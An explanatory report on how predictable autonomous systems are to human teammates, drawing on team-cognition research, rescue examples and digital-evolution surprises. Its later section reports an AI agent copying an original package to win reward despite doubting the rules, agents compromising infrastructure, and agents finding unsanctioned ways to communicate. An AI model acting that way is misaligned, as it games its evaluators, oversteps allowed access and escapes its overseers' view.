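# How predictable autonomous systems are to their human teammates in high-stakes operations

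## What does it mean for a machine teammate to be predictable?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions for some time without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include search drones, ground robots and much of the automation in an airliner's cockpit. In experiments, researchers usually call such a program an agent. Autonomy comes in degrees. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes it as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to determine the best course of action. People working alongside a system with that latitude have to anticipate its actions, much as they anticipate each other's. Its predictability is how well a particular person can say in advance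 what it will do in a given situation.

Suppose a gas explosion has damaged a block of flats. Two firefighters are searching the ground floor, and an officer directs them from the entrance. A small drone with a thermal camera has gone up the stairwell to look for survivors, on a route chosen by its software. The crew will wear breathing apparatus and shut off the gas whatever the drone does, but some of their other decisions depend on what they expect it to do next. If the firefighters expect it to cover the second floor, they can leave that floor for later and start on the first. If they expect it back down the stairwell within a minute, they should not set off up the stairs with a stretcher. Before one of them shuts a door to hold back smoke, she needs some idea of whether the drone is about to fly out through it. The officer has had no signal from upstairs for forty seconds and has to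 decide whether that means an empty room, a slow search or a dead radio link.

### Predictable to whom?

How predictable a drone is depends on who is predicting it and in what situation. The engineer who wrote its route planner knows that it heads for the nearest unmapped space and turns for home at 30 per cent battery, so with a floor plan she can predict most of its turns. A firefighter on the stairs who sees the same drone hover outside a doorway, swing round and leave has no idea why. The engineer could be left guessing too if a wall has collapsed and her plan doesn't show it.

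Spazian and colleagues reach the same view from research on weapons. They write that predictability varies with the operator's capacity to understand the system and with the system's environment, and that it is neither static nor universally measurable. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes additions for driverless vehicles to a safety standard that assumes a human driver, and includes the observer in its definition of predictability. It defines predictability as how far other road users can anticipate the vehicle's near-future behaviour from its motion, its signals and the scene before they must commit to a response. Anyone who claims that a vehicle is predictable has to specify the class of observer: pedestrian, cyclist, car driver or professional truck driver.

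The deadline in that definition also applies in the stairwell. Shinde and colleagues require that the observer become confident of the vehicle's true goal while enough time remains to react, and different observers need different amounts of time. A firefighter with free hands can step aside in a second, but two people carrying a loaded stretcher need longer, so the same turn of the drone may come early enough for the firefighter and too late for them.

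Legibility and surprisal are related terms that describe predictability from the observer's side. Legibility is how quickly an observer can infer a system's goal from the start of its movement. Surprisal measures how unexpected an action was after it has occurred. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer had assigned to the action, so it is zero for an action the observer thought certain and rises as that probability falls.

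How well an observer can predict a system also depends on the information and computing power available to them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predicting AI performance as a separate research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average journey score of 62.5 per cent. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's depends on fog. Two more need both facts for a good forecast, and for the last two no simple formula using bends and fog works at all. A passenger who knows only the shape of the road can therefore foresee the first system's failures well and the last system's hardly at all. The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor in a given family can achieve with a given amount of data and computing. Under this definition, a firefighter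 is a predictor with very limited resources, who has only a few seconds, a partial view and no access to the code.

An agent may be easier for another agent to predict than for a person. In self-play, an agent learns a task by playing with copies of itself, and it can pick up habits that work well with those copies but make no sense to a human partner.

### Four requirements of joint activity

A rescue crew is engaged in joint activity, an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate and depend on one another, whereas a pedestrian only needs to anticipate a car for a few seconds. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) took the idea from the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation and extended it to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. The parties must actually depend on one another, so two musicians who play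 the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. Similarly, a drone that maps the roof while the crew searches the cellar is working in parallel with the crew. Their work becomes joint in the stairwell, where each can block the other.

In their account, such activity is based on an agreement to work together and requires the parties to be mutually predictable, have sufficient common ground and be able to redirect one another.

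They call the agreement the Basic Compact and explain it with a convoy of two cars, an example they adapt from Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, so he could follow her. But if she has not agreed to lead him, she may speed through traffic and lose him. If she takes a string of side streets, he may think she is lost and give up. If he takes a wrong turn, she may think he now knows the way and stop leading him. Once they have agreed, Alice slows down, avoids the short but complicated route, and must signal Bob before she goes off on her own. The compact is usually tacit, the parties have to keep renewing it, and it includes a commitment to stay reasonably predictable. A drone cannot make a promise as Alice can, but its designers can build in some of the conduct that the promise would require, above all a clear warning when it is about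 to drop out of the search.

Members of a team are mutually predictable when each can anticipate the others well enough to plan around them. Klein and colleagues call this "interpredictability" and include in it how long an action will take, how difficult it is and what skill it needs. Knowing that the drone will search the third floor is of limited use to an officer who can't tell whether the search will take two minutes or ten. Shared scripts help because they give meaning even to inaction. If the crew and the drone's designers had agreed that the drone would transmit only when its camera found a heat source, forty seconds of silence would suggest that it hadn't found one, though the officer would still need another way to rule out a dead link. Mutual predictability also requires the drone to anticipate people. If its software doesn't forecast where the stretcher party will be, the people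 must do all the anticipating.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and Klein and colleagues regard it as perhaps the most important basis for mutual predictability. It lets a relay runner shout "stick" and have the next runner reach back for the baton without further explanation. The parties bring some of it with them, such as training and local procedure. The rest comes from what has happened so far and from the current state of the work. Common ground decays unless somebody repairs it. If the firefighters saw part of the second-floor landing give way five minutes ago but the drone's map still shows a clear passage, they and the drone no longer have common ground about that route. Research on teams uses a narrower term, "shared mental model", for overlapping knowledge of the task, the equipment and one another that lets team members form the same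 expectations. A shared mental model makes implicit coordination possible, in which people adjust to teammates by anticipating their needs, without waiting for a request.

Directability is how far teammates can change what a system is doing while the work is under way, and in a team of equals it too has to be mutual. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named it as one of two characteristics that designers must build into automation from the beginning. The other is observability, how far teammates can see the system's state, intentions and progress, which gives the firefighter a basis for predicting what the drone will do. A poor prediction matters less when the firefighter can also direct the drone, because someone who can halt it with one word has less need to know in advance where it will go.

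### Reliability, determinism, explanation and trust

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly, whether or not anyone could foresee how. A drone that always drifts half a metre to the left is unreliable but predictable, and its operator can compensate by aiming half a metre to the right. A drone that finds every survivor by routes nobody can guess is reliable but unpredictable, and a rescue crew may well prefer the first one. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which grew out of a structured survey of experts, makes the same distinction because a system can fail predictably. Yet the same entry also ties predictability to how accurately the AI executes its task, which makes reliability part of predictability again. The two are easy to confuse because anyone can forecast that a system that nearly always succeeds will succeed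 again.

Predictability and good performance are separate properties. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a system that fails every time is perfectly predictable, so it recommends looking for systems that are predictable and also produce good results. An automation surprise, in which a system does something its operator did not expect, often happens while the system is working as designed. A system that adapts more closely to its circumstances may cause more of these surprises.

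Determinism is a property of the machine alone, meaning that the same inputs and internal state always produce the same action. A drone whose software would repeat its flight exactly, given the same sensor readings, can still baffle a firefighter who has no access to those readings. *Predictability*, an essay on real-time computing, criticizes engineers in the field for treating "determinism" and "predictability" as synonyms, and places determinism at the top of a scale of predictability. That placement is right for an observer with complete information and unlimited computing power. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts this in its formal treatment, but adds that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. Some randomness may also do a teammate no harm. A drone that chooses at random between two adjacent rooms is still predictable enough for an officer who only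 needs to know that it will stay on the third floor.

Predictability and explainability are connected, but a machine can have either without the other. Explanations usually come after the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, where what matters is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. Similarly, a flight log that accounts for every detail of a drone's crash explains it well but doesn't help the firefighter who was standing underneath. People can also predict behavior they can't explain. A crew that has seen its drone turn back at mirrors a dozen times will expect it to do so again, whatever the cause. An explanation given in advance may still improve the crew's next prediction.

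Trust is a person's attitude toward a machine, and it doesn't always match how well they can predict what the machine will do. A crew may trust a new drone because of its maker's reputation, even though they can't predict any of its turns. They may also distrust a drone that drifts left, even though they know its error to the centimetre. The European Union's expert group on AI, quoted in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, counts beliefs about predictability, competence and integrity among those that make up trust. A crew that trusts a machine only for reasons other than its predictability has little to plan with.

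### Action, plan, outcome and failure

Teammates who ask what a machine will do may need different predictions. The firefighter on the stairs wants to know the drone's next action a few seconds ahead; for urban traffic, Shinde and colleagues suggest a horizon of three to five seconds. The officer dividing up the building wants to know the drone's plan, meaning the order in which it will take the floors. A forecast of the plan can be right even when many forecasts of single actions are wrong, since a drone may dodge a hanging cable in a way nobody expected and still reach the third floor when the officer thought it would.

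The incident commander outside may care only whether the drone will check every room before its battery runs out. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes measurable outcomes of this kind, such as success or safety, its main target and calls them validity indicators. It argues that forecasting complete behaviour is often impractical and sometimes unwanted, because people turn to AI partly for outputs they could not have produced themselves. Someone who commissions a marketing speech from a language model, for example, hopes for surprising sentences and wants to foresee only that the speech will persuade and will not offend. The argument works well for tasks that people hand over and collect later. It is weaker where people and machines share a space, because a firefighter who knows that the mission will succeed still does not know where the drone's rotors will be.

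The crew can also try to predict when and how the drone will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions under which a predictor expects valid operation the "validity envelope", and argues that a fragile system becomes useful once people know its envelope. If a drone loses its position only in thick smoke, the crew can keep it out of thick smoke. People's knowledge of how a system fails is often much vaguer. Spazian and colleagues observe that all autonomous systems fail, so people may have grounds to anticipate harm without knowing when or how it will occur. They raise this as a puzzle about legal responsibility, but it is also a practical problem for the officer, who can use such knowledge to justify holding a spare drone in reserve but not to decide whether the stairs are safe now.

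### The Turing Institute and UNIDIR definitions

Two reports, one from the Alan Turing Institute and one from UNIDIR, have tried to define predictability for policymakers. In the Turing report, *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define an AI system's predictability as how well "one" can say what it will do. Their definition covers correct and incorrect outcomes alike. An outcome is predictable if someone could have foreseen it at the time of deployment, regardless of whether it follows logically from the system's workings. They argue that even a system designed and developed without error may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and that no one could have foreseen when it was deployed.

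*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, starts from people's expectation that "AI should do what we expect it to do" and that they should be able to make sense of why it did it. The first part of this expectation concerns predictability and the second concerns understandability, which the study pairs throughout. *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), the notice announcing the study, refers to "significant ambiguity" about what either word means for an intelligent system.

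The definitions differ in a few ways. A drone that does what the crew foresaw, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, is fully predictable by the Turing standard but meets only half of UNIDIR's. The Turing definition leaves the observer as an unspecified "one", whereas Spazian and colleagues, drawing on Holland Michel's study, make predictability depend on the particular operator and surroundings. Taddeo and colleagues do consider people when they discuss governance, where they want rules to focus on teams of humans and machines rather than on AI systems alone. The difference that matters most to a rescue crew concerns when to make the prediction. Deployment is the right moment for an official deciding whether to approve a system, but a firefighter has to predict afresh at every landing, using whatever she has learned since the drone took off.

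## How do trained human teams anticipate one another?

People who have trained together seldom have to work out a teammate's next action from scratch. Klein and colleagues describe two anaesthetists working during brain surgery. The senior one left during a quiet stretch to check on another case. While he was away the patient's heart slowed, and the junior one treated it, slightly overshot and paged him. The senior one came back, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic," meaning that the heart was now beating fast. His colleague answered that this was better than bradycardic, meaning slow. The exchange would have meant almost nothing to an outsider, but the senior doctor learned from it that the fast rate came from treating a slow one, which is the worse problem in this operation.

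They needed so few words because each knew the medicine, the operation and the other's job. Psychologists have spent more than thirty years trying to measure that kind of knowledge and how much it helps.

### What teammates know in common

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which lets them explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. The idea was already common in research on people operating machines when Cannon-Bowers and Salas applied it to teams in 1990. They had noticed that expert teams often coordinate without talking, according to DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010).

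Researchers usually divide a shared mental model into knowledge of the task, including the equipment, and knowledge of the team. For the crew in the stairwell, task knowledge includes how smoke moves up a shaft and how long a cylinder of air lasts, and team knowledge includes who calls a retreat and who goes through a door first. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models*, report that theorists expect shared knowledge to help when teammates have little time or opportunity to talk.

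In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner tested this on 56 pairs of undergraduates, who flew missions together in a combat flight simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately compared concepts from the work two at a time. An algorithm turned the answers into networks, and the researchers scored how closely the partners' networks matched. Pairs with closer matches, on either the task or the team, later worked together better and performed better. The researchers found that team process, meaning how the partners worked together during the mission, accounted for the entire link between matching and performance. This fits the idea that similar knowledge helps by making partners easier to anticipate. But the researchers measured similarity rather than manipulating it, so abler students may have had both more closely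 matched networks and better missions.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,738 teams and about 18,000 people. They included research on "transactive memory", a team's knowledge of which member knows what, and called both "team cognition". After they corrected for measurement error, team cognition correlated with team performance at 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Cohesion and behavioural process together explained 11.6 per cent of the differences in performance between teams, and adding cognition raised the figure to 18.4 per cent. The correlation was stronger when people rated the team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective score such as targets destroyed (0.31), perhaps because raters credit teams that look well coordinated.

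The results for the two kinds of knowledge differ considerably:

| Correlation with | Shared mental models | Transactive memory |
|---|---|---|
| Team process | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Team performance | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Performance, objective measures only | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Performance in action teams | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Action teams carry out physical, time-sensitive work together. Military combat teams are an example, and a rescue crew would count as one too. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected shared models to predict performance best in these teams, but the correlation was only 0.25, compared with 0.40 in teams that make decisions and 0.52 in project teams. This conflicts with the idea that shared knowledge matters most when there is no time to talk. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), suggests one explanation. It concludes that team cognition matters most for performance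 where a team's composition, leadership, structure or technology offers few substitutes for it. Many action teams have drills and a clear chain of command, so a mismatch between two members' models may harm their performance less.

Part of transactive memory's lead in the table probably comes from how researchers measure it. Some questionnaires cover how well members coordinate as well as who knows what, so the answers naturally correlate with team process. The correlation with process was 0.68 with these broad questionnaires and 0.55 when researchers asked only about specialization. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues later updated the database in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017). Shared models had become the better predictor of performance, while transactive memory remained the better predictor of process.

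A shared model can also be wrong. If two firefighters both mistakenly believe that a staircase is sound, each can predict that the other will climb it, but it may still collapse. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus analyzed the similarity of teammates' models separately from their accuracy, which was usually judged against an expert's model. The two had nearly equal correlations with performance (0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy).

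### Sending information before anyone asks for it

In explicit coordination, team members ask for the information they need and answer one another's requests. This works until everyone is busy, when each request interrupts someone. Implicit coordination avoids these interruptions because members send the information their colleagues need without being asked, and leave out the rest.

The US Navy tried to teach teams to anticipate one another after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to stop an Iraqi missile attack, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes an experiment that simulated a cruiser's combat information centre. A tactical action officer led four specialists, who handled electronic warfare, air defence, tactical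 information and the identification of contacts. The scenarios took place in crowded waters and often ended without the team learning what an approaching aircraft had intended.

Green reports on six teams of five at the Naval Postgraduate School. Two teams served as controls. Two learned to recognize signs of stress, watch for an overloaded colleague, offer help and shift from explicit to implicit coordination. The last two received the same training, and their action officer also gave periodic summaries of how he saw the situation, to keep the team's mental models aligned. Once he had given his view, the others needed to report only what contradicted it. Every team played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before the training stage and two more after it.

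The training significantly changed the teams' performance, but Green found no conclusive effect of stress. With only two teams in each condition, the experiment was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who helped develop this line of training, published the better-known account in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), where trained teams improved on their earlier scores and outperformed a control group. But the training taught several skills at once. A team that learns to help an overloaded member may do better even if nobody anticipates anything, so the improvement can't all be attributed to implicit coordination. The general benefit of team training is less controversial. Delise (2010) found a positive relation between training and team effectiveness across 21 studies.

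### Learning a teammate's job

A firefighter who has worked the pump knows how long water takes to arrive after a crew calls for it, and so does not call twice. Cross-training deliberately gives people this kind of knowledge by teaching them the duties of another position. It should help them predict a colleague's actions, because they learn what the colleague can see from that position, what keeps the colleague busy, and which messages arrive too late to use.

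In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996), Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues assigned students to pairs with or without cross-training and gave them a light or heavy workload. Cross-trained pairs showed better teamwork, communicated more effectively and performed better. Workload did not change the size of the benefit, although the researchers had expected it to. Students in short laboratory tasks have few other ways to learn how their partners work, so the benefit may be smaller for professionals who have watched their colleagues work for years.

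### Procedures for people who have never met

Crews often can't build up years of shared experience, because members rotate, resign or come from different organizations. Standard procedures let them predict what someone in a given role will do without knowing that person. Two airline pilots, for example, may meet for the first time an hour before departure and still fly together safely, because both know who will make each check and what the other will answer.

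Some procedures are specific to one workplace or team. Klein and colleagues give the example of a surgical team, whose members know how a particular hospital performs a particular operation, and note that procedures differ slightly between hospitals and even between teams in the same hospital. A newcomer who doesn't know these differences may hand over the right instrument a step too early. Procedures also offer little help when something unexpected happens. Klein and colleagues observe that some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they could not manage complex coordination, and they mention international peacekeeping missions as groups that may struggle to maintain the agreement to work together. Simple plans are somewhat less efficient, but they make it easier for strangers to foresee one another's actions.

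### Reading a partner's movements

Two people carrying a stretcher round a bend need to predict each other over fractions of a second, with no manual for doing so. One way is for each to use their own mind and body as a model of the other's. Klein and colleagues describe a simple version, in which a person assumes others see events as she does and will react as she would. They consider this reasonable in many settings but less powerful than imagining the events from the other person's position.

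According to Sebanz (2009), people depend on the ability to act together, both as individuals and as a species. Reacting to a partner would often be too slow, so people have to predict what the partner will do. There is evidence that they do this partly with the motor system they use for their own actions. When two people take turns, the motor system of the one waiting can become active before the other responds. Skilled partners also use predictive models to keep time together, for instance in a piano duet, according to Wolf, Sebanz and Knoblich in *Joint action coordination in expert-novice pairs*. They studied whether an expert can predict a novice's poor timing, which is a harder test because the expert would not play that way.

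### Making oneself easier to predict

People can also make themselves easier for a partner to predict. *Making oneself predictable* (Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people do this when they have to coordinate without a continuous view of each other's actions. Pairs sat side by side and pressed keys in response to a signal. In two experiments they tried to press at the same moment, and in a third, one directly after the other. In all three, people's timing varied less from trial to trial than when they did the same task alone, and the steadier pairs coordinated better. That relation disappeared when two people worked next to each other without trying to coordinate.

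A follow-up by Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013), *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, used a longer movement. Twelve pairs of students each steered a cursor, drawn as a spaceship, round an asteroid belt to a planet, and tried to arrive together. In one of the two conditions, a board hid each student's screen and movements from the partner. With the board in place, they moved faster and more regularly, and they arrived just as closely together as without it. Speed probably helped them to be regular, since people's timing tends to vary less when they act quickly. But regularity predicted good coordination even after the researchers controlled for speed.

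Some of that link is simple arithmetic, because if two people who cannot watch each other each keep steady time, the gap between their arrivals also stays steady. The better evidence that steadiness was a strategy is that the students became more regular when the board went up. Vesper and colleagues also shuffled the data, pairing one student's arrival on a given trial with the partner's arrival on another. This reduced measured coordination much more for trials with a full view than for trials with the board. Students who could see each other adjusted to what the partner was doing at that moment, while students behind the board relied more on a general habit that would work with any partner who did the same.

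These are small laboratory tasks with students, and nobody's safety was at stake, but the behaviour also appears elsewhere. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* reviews experiments in which two people grasp objects together and one of them leads. The leader tends to make more regular movements, which gives the follower a clearer signal. Alice does something similar when she slows down for Bob in the convoy. People therefore seem good at predicting their teammates in large part because the teammates make themselves predictable when they know somebody is trying to follow them.

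### Is team skill in the members' heads?

In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), Nancy Cooke and colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity, made up of the members' interactions while they work. Researchers should therefore study it in the whole team and in the setting where the work takes place. This view rejects an assumption behind most research on shared mental models, that a team's skill consists of knowledge stored in its members.

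If coordination depends on shared knowledge, a researcher who questions each firefighter separately before a fire should be able to predict how well the crew will coordinate from how much their answers overlap. Replacing one of them with a stranger should make the crew coordinate less well, but a dead radio should do only limited damage, because each firefighter can still work out what the others are doing. If Cooke and colleagues are right, the interviews would miss most of the skill. Two crews with identical answers could perform very differently because one has learned to pass messages at the right moment, and losing the radio would remove part of that skill. A crew that had practised many patterns of interaction should also cope best with a surprise, even if its members knew less about one another's jobs.

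Two experiments favour the interactive view on that last point. *Team coordination dynamics* compared teams that stayed together with teams whose members had been mixed, and introduced "roadblocks", sudden changes in the task environment. A conventional analysis did not reveal the differences between them, but a method that tracked how coordination changed over time showed that the mixed teams were more stable and more adaptive, despite having little history of working together. More stable teams overcame more roadblocks. On the shared-knowledge account, the teams that stayed together should have had the advantage.

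*Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared three training methods on a simulated drone mission: cross-training, training in set procedures, and "perturbation training", in which instructors disrupt the team's usual ways of interacting so that it has to find others. Cross-training increased the members' shared knowledge of teamwork, but the teams with perturbation training did best in most of the missions that tested how they adapted to new situations. The teams trained in procedures adapted least.

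This evidence does not rule out a role for shared knowledge. In the regression by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, team cognition still predicted performance after they accounted for behavioural process, which should not happen if interaction alone explains performance. A defender of the interactive view can answer that their measures of process were crude and that some of their measures of cognition included questions about coordination. The flight-simulator result is consistent with both views, because shared knowledge is still useful if it helps only by improving interaction. The most plausible reading is that overlapping knowledge is enough for familiar work, but practice in changing how the team interacts matters more when the work becomes unfamiliar.

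### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949 a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed near a wildfire at Mann Gulch in Montana. A local fire guard joined them on the ground, making sixteen men. They expected a routine job. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading them towards the Missouri River when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and blocked the way. He turned them back uphill and soon told them to drop their tools. With the flames close behind, he lit a second fire in the grass ahead and told the men to join him in the burned patch, where the main fire would have no fuel, but none of them did. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived, two others escaped over the ridge, and thirteen men died.

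Dodge's plan worked, but his crew could not have foreseen it. From what they knew about fires and foremen, they would have expected him to run, and stopping to light a fire in front of people fleeing one would have made him look insane. They had no procedure for what he did, and they had little of the experience working under him that might have persuaded them to trust an order they did not understand.

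In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organizational psychologist Karl Weick traces the deaths to the collapse of the crew's organization. He argues that the order to drop the tools left the men unsure whether they were still a crew with a leader or just individuals running from a fire, and that once the roles had gone they could no longer make sense of what Dodge was doing. One remedy he suggests resembles an extensive form of cross-training. In this "virtual role system", every member keeps all the crew's roles in mind and can rebuild the team when its visible structure fails. Weick's reading is hard to test against simpler ones, such as noise, exhaustion and a lack of time, because few witnesses survived. Even on the simplest reading, the crew had only seconds to understand an action that none of them had ever seen. Implicit coordination could not help them do that,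 so they needed the action explained to them before the fire arrived.

### Which mechanisms need a human-like partner?

Standard procedures require the least from a partner. If a drone always announces its turn for home and always leaves by the same window, the crew can rely on it without knowing how it makes decisions. Regular timing doesn't require a human-like partner either. The students behind the board used a habit that depended little on what the other person was doing, and a machine can keep steadier time than any student. But people become steadier when they intend to coordinate. A machine would have to be regular all the time or detect when somebody is relying on it.

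Implicit coordination requires the partner to know what a teammate will need and when. Designers can build in that knowledge for a well-defined job, for example by having the drone send its video to whichever firefighter is about to enter the room it has just filmed. Shared mental models are a harder case. For prediction, both partners need to form the same expectations, which they could in principle do from very different inner workings. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people worked with dogs and drones in the search. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* notes that a dog or a drone can be an important part of the team without searching as a human would or using the same cues. Handlers don't share a dog's sense of smell, but they learn what its bark means through long practice with the animal. Cooke and colleagues emphasize this kind of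 skill, which requires a partner whose responses stay consistent enough to learn.

Cross-training only partly carries over to teams with autonomous systems. A firefighter who flies a drone by hand can learn how narrow its camera view is and how badly it handles a draught, but not how its software chooses between two doorways, because she makes that choice herself when flying it.

Predicting a teammate's actions by imagining what you would do depends more than other methods on the teammate being human. It works between two firefighters because they have similar bodies and senses, and similar reasons to fear a sagging ceiling. The habit is hard to stop, and a firefighter may well apply it to a drone too. If she would never go back into a room she had just searched, she will expect the drone to stay out as well, and may step into the doorway as it returns.

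## Why do autonomous systems surprise their own designers?

Engineers misjudge autonomous systems even when they know the code, mainly because the designers of a learning system do not write its behaviour. They write an objective, which scores how well the system is doing, and a procedure that searches for behaviour with a high score. Then they run the procedure to see what behaviour it finds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites a well-known result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

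Surprise here means observing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, so it depends on the observer, as predictability does. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and most recorded surprises look obvious after somebody has explained them.

### Objectives met in unintended ways

In digital evolution, a program creates many variants of a design, scores each one and makes slightly altered copies of the best. In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to breed virtual creatures out of simulated blocks, hoping that they would develop limbs or a snake-like crawl. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they reached high speeds by falling over as soon as scoring began. Some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims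 had to let each creature settle before he started scoring it.

Karl Sims wanted his simulated creatures to walk, but he scored them on speed. An evolutionary search keeps any design that raises the score, and it finds bodies that topple over long before it finds legs that work. Correcting the score may only create a different mismatch between what is measured and what the designer wants. When Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, he first scored the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. This produced a long pole with a heavy head, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air.

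Some automated searches exploit flaws in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Solutions scored better if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Almost at once, some solutions got nearly perfect scores. They applied so much force that the number recording it in the simulator rolled over to zero, so the landing was scored as perfectly gentle.

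Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. But they think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

Engineers call the same problem reward hacking when it occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of a break-in by its own agents, describes an agent that was told to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. It had questioned in its written reasoning whether the rules allowed this, but went ahead anyway. Anyone who watched Sims's creatures could see that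 they were falling, but the copied package would have looked like excellent work to anyone who checked only the result. A search drone trained to cover as many rooms per minute as possible could similarly learn to glance through each doorway and fly on, and its designers might not notice until a crew relied on its map.

### Conditions unlike those in training

Training shapes a system's behaviour only through the situations it includes. Several different rules may fit those situations equally well but lead to different behaviour in new ones, and designers can't tell from good scores which rule the system has learned.

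Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other item. Such a network would have eaten poison as soon as two poisonous items came in a row. The experimenters discovered the problem only when they analyzed the networks more closely, and they fixed it by randomizing the order.

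In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they avoided removal and still replicated quickly outside the test.

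Agents can also carry a trained behaviour into situations where their designers didn't want it. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up tasks and communicate through a dedicated tool, but it intends most of its agents to work in isolation. While investigating the break-in, the company found rare cases during training in which agents without the tool had found other ways to communicate. OpenAI believes these agents had generalized from the multi-agent training. It does not report testing whether the behaviour still appears without that training, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

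The software around a model can also greatly affect its behavior. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure during the kind of evaluation that had gone wrong. ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Someone who had only seen a model with those additions would have had a poor basis for predicting what it would do without them.

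### Different actions from the same request

Most language models choose their words partly at random. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the program draws one. An early draw affects everything that follows, so an agent built on such a model may respond to the same request with different actions on different days. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, the same question about being disconnected, and it responded differently almost every time.

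Randomness of this kind limits even a perfectly informed observer. If a drone at a junction takes the left-hand door 70 per cent of the time, at random, the best possible forecast is a 70 per cent chance of left. Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower scores are better. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates the average score for a biased coin with the same odds as 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Knowing the exact odds therefore improves the score only slightly, and further study of the drone would not help unless it revealed the random draws themselves.

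### Consistent and random errors

A crew can do more about consistent errors than random ones. A drone that always lands half a metre to the left has the same average squared error, 0.25 square metres, as one that lands half a metre to the left or right with equal probability. But aiming half a metre to the right corrects only the first drone.

Statisticians express the difference by splitting the error into two parts:

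error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely results scatter around that average. The steady drone's error is all bias, and the erratic drone's is all variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick the same wrong answer, while variance is a tendency to switch between answers. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

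The study measured it in Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software faults, and answering questions about safety. The study generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, it also varied the worked examples shown before each question, so the variance there includes the effect of those small changes in the input.

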